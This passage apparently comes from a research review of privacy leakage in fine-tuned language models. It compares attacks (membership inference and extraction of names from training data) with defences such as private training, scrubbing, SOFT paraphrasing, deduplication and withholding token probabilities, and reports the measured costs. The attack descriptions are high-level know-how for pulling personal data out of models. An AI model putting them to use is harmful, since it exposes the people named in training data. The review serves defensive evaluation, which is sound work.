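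Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining distribution leaks more, even if the model never saw those exact texts. Books from the pretraining set and held-out books had nearly the same scores, but the evidence that closer data leaks more is mixed. With a shadow model at ε = 8, SAMSum leaked as much as the familiar books and emails, so the lower average for unfamiliar data comes entirely from the German articles. With the base model as the reference, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data is more consistent but small.

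The shadow-model results at ε = 0.1 are also higher than the guarantee should allow. The highest possible AUC is 0.525, or about 0.55 if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record but not swapping one for another. Unless the private training was faulty, averages of 0.59 to 0.67 must come partly from something other than the target model's training on those records. The shadow model may have trained on the test's non-members. It would then predict them unusually well, and the attack could recognize them even if the target model had learned nothing. The base model had not trained on them, and its scores stayed within the limit. This weakens the paper's case for using ε below 0.1, but not the mathematical case for a small ε.

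The two studies also disagree about tuning methods, so developers can't yet rely on either ranking. Du and colleagues found the best balance of privacy and perplexity with full fine-tuning, while Marek and colleagues found it with LoRA. On GitHub code at ε = 8, where both methods had a perplexity of 4.8, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning gave planted secrets little protection in the benchmark but protected them well in Du and colleagues' experiments.

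### Facts that appear in several records

DP-SGD usually protects one record at a time, but a private fact may appear in many. If eight emails mention that Jane Doe has cancer, removing one changes the model very little, because the model can still learn the diagnosis from the other seven. For a group of *k* records, the guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε, and δ grows too. At ε = 1 per email, the guarantee for her diagnosis is only ε = 8, which permits an attack almost any detection rate.

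Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between hiding who contributed a text and hiding whom it is about. Names in their Enron data occurred about 12 times each, so a guarantee of ε = 8 per record weakens to ε = 96 for a typical name. Private training can still help protect repeated text in practice. Du and colleagues planted about 92 copies of a secret code in WikiText, and private training at ε = 50 greatly reduced its exposure, even though the guarantee for all the copies together weakened to ε = 4,600.

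A hospital can strengthen the privacy guarantee by treating all of a patient's notes as one unit, but this requires more noise. Doing the same for a company's email is harder because the developer would first have to find every message that contains a person's address, including messages between other colleagues.

### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing software finds names, addresses and other personal details and replaces them with placeholders before training. When Lukas and colleagues scrubbed the court cases, extraction and reconstruction fell to 0%, and inference from 100 candidates fell to 1%, the rate expected by chance. However, they used the same kind of software to scrub the data and to count the leaks, so a name missed in the training data could also go uncounted in the output.

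Scrubbing gave much less protection against membership inference, lowering the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82, because the rest of a sentence can still identify the record. It also raised perplexity from 9 to 16. Adding private training at ε = 8 lowered the AUC to about 0.5 without raising perplexity further, so the two defences work well together.

Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio, a widely used scrubber from Microsoft, on their medical and legal conversations. It found every email address but correctly labelled only 53% of location mentions. It masked another 9% under the wrong label and left the remaining 38% in the text. Presidio also masked every date of birth, but only 13% of what it masked as dates was correct. The rest included ZIP codes and quantities of medication.

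These errors made the models less useful. The scrubbed model often wrote placeholders where the user needed real details, for example in an email to a doctor. On tasks that required personal information, the share of answers without placeholders fell from 100% to 64.3% in the medical set and 84.8% in the legal set. Perplexity reflected little of this loss, rising only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data.

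Even a scrubber that removed every name and address would leave other clues to people's identities. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A scrubber also can't easily recognize a description of someone's appearance as personal information.

### Selective obfuscation

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, tried paraphrasing the records that seemed most exposed to membership inference:

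1. Train on the original dataset once.
2. Before each further epoch, compute the average loss on validation data.
3. Select the training records with a lower loss than this average.
4. Have another language model paraphrase the second half of each selected record.
5. Train on the paraphrased records together with the unselected originals.

Zhang and colleagues tested SOFT on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using ten attacks and six datasets with 1,000 members each. On average, the attacks' AUC fell from 0.819 after ordinary full fine-tuning to 0.540 with SOFT, and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 36.0% to 2.9%. On scientific papers, perplexity was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT. SOFT therefore lost 29% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, though Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as a perplexity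 increase of only 7%. The difference was smaller when a language model graded answers to questions about the data, with average scores of 0.68 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.66 for SOFT.

SOFT compared well with private LoRA training on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The strongest combined attack had about the same AUC against private training at ε = 1 (0.566) as against SOFT (0.573), but private training gave a much worse perplexity (12.86, compared with 11.58). The untuned model's perplexity was 13.19, so private training had improved it only slightly. However, private training provides a formal privacy guarantee, which SOFT lacks.

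SOFT's selection rule may also miss some of the unusual records that most need protection. If the average validation loss is 2.0 and training lowers the loss on an unusual case history from 5.0 to 3.0, SOFT leaves the case history unchanged because its loss is still above average, but an attacker who compares the model with its base model would see the large drop in loss.

The tests may understate this weakness, because the attacks that needed a reference model used OpenLLaMA-7B instead of the actual base model. When an attacker imitated the defence by paraphrasing the candidates, the combined attack found 14.9% of members on the scientific papers, up from 3.3%. This more than fourfold rise is a loss of protection, although Zhang and colleagues say that SOFT's performance "remains unaffected".

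SOFT is also a poor defence against extraction. A paraphrase can keep a patient's name and diagnosis, and the first half of every selected record stays unchanged. A developer who uses a commercial model to paraphrase the records also has to send private data to another company. When Zhang and colleagues used the small open model BART instead, the combined attack found 12.9% of members among the scientific papers.

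### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicate records should reduce extraction, because a model memorises more of a text that appears more often in its training data, as Tan and colleagues showed with planted identifiers. Deduplication also makes the guarantee of private training more meaningful, because it leaves fewer facts spread over several records.

Deduplication doesn't remove details that recur in otherwise different records, such as email signatures, or prevent membership inference on records that occur only once. None of the studies discussed here fine-tuned the same model on data before and after deduplication, so they don't show how it affects privacy or quality.

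### Restricting the output

A company that offers a model through an interface can withhold token probabilities, which makes precise comparisons with the base model much harder. An attacker who sees only generated text would need tens of thousands of samples to tell whether one token's probability is 0.001 or 0.00135, a typical change in the EZ-MIA experiments.

Withholding probabilities weakens other attacks much less. Lu and colleagues' attack had an AUC 0.03 to 0.18 lower with text alone than with probabilities, and an attacker who samples names from an empty prompt needs only text. Returning only the top few probabilities is an even weaker defence, as Furukawa and Oprea's attack on Gemini showed.

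A developer can also filter personal details out of the model's output. When Lukas and colleagues masked these details in the output of their unprotected model, perplexity rose from 9 to 14, as much as it did with private training. Output restrictions require no changes to training, but they leave the memorized data in the weights, so they don't protect it if someone publishes or steals the model.

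### Testing against stronger attacks

Ilić and colleagues propose EZ-MIA as a new baseline for testing defences, and their later learned classifier is stronger on average. None of the results above comes from either attack. EZ-MIA can find many members that the plain ratio misses, so a defence that stops the plain ratio may still leave many records exposed. EZ-MIA could also improve extraction by helping attackers pick out real training text from many samples. For private training with ε of 1 or less, the bound also covers future attacks. The other defences, and private training at ε = 8, need retesting as attacks improve.

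| Defence | Measured effect on leakage | Measured cost | Tested against the strongest known attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training, ε = 8 | Names extracted from court cases: 23.0% → 3.0%; membership AUC: 0.96 → 0.5 | Perplexity: 9 → 14 | No; older attacks |
| Scrubbing | Names extracted from court cases: 23.0% → 0%; membership AUC: 0.96 → 0.82 | Perplexity: 9 → 16; usable answers on medical tasks: 100% → 64.3% | No; older attacks |
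| Scrubbing and private training, ε = 8 | Names extracted from court cases: 23.0% → 0%; membership AUC: 0.96 → 0.5 | Perplexity: 9 → 16 | No; older attacks |
| SOFT | Members found at 1% FPR: 36.0% → 2.9% | Perplexity on scientific papers: 9.78 → 10.49 | No; an adapted attack found 14.9% on scientific papers |
| Deduplication | No direct trial; planted identifiers leak less with fewer copies | Not measured | No |
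| Withholding token probabilities | Membership AUC lower by 0.03 to 0.18 | None for users who need only text | No; EZ-MIA can't run directly without probabilities |
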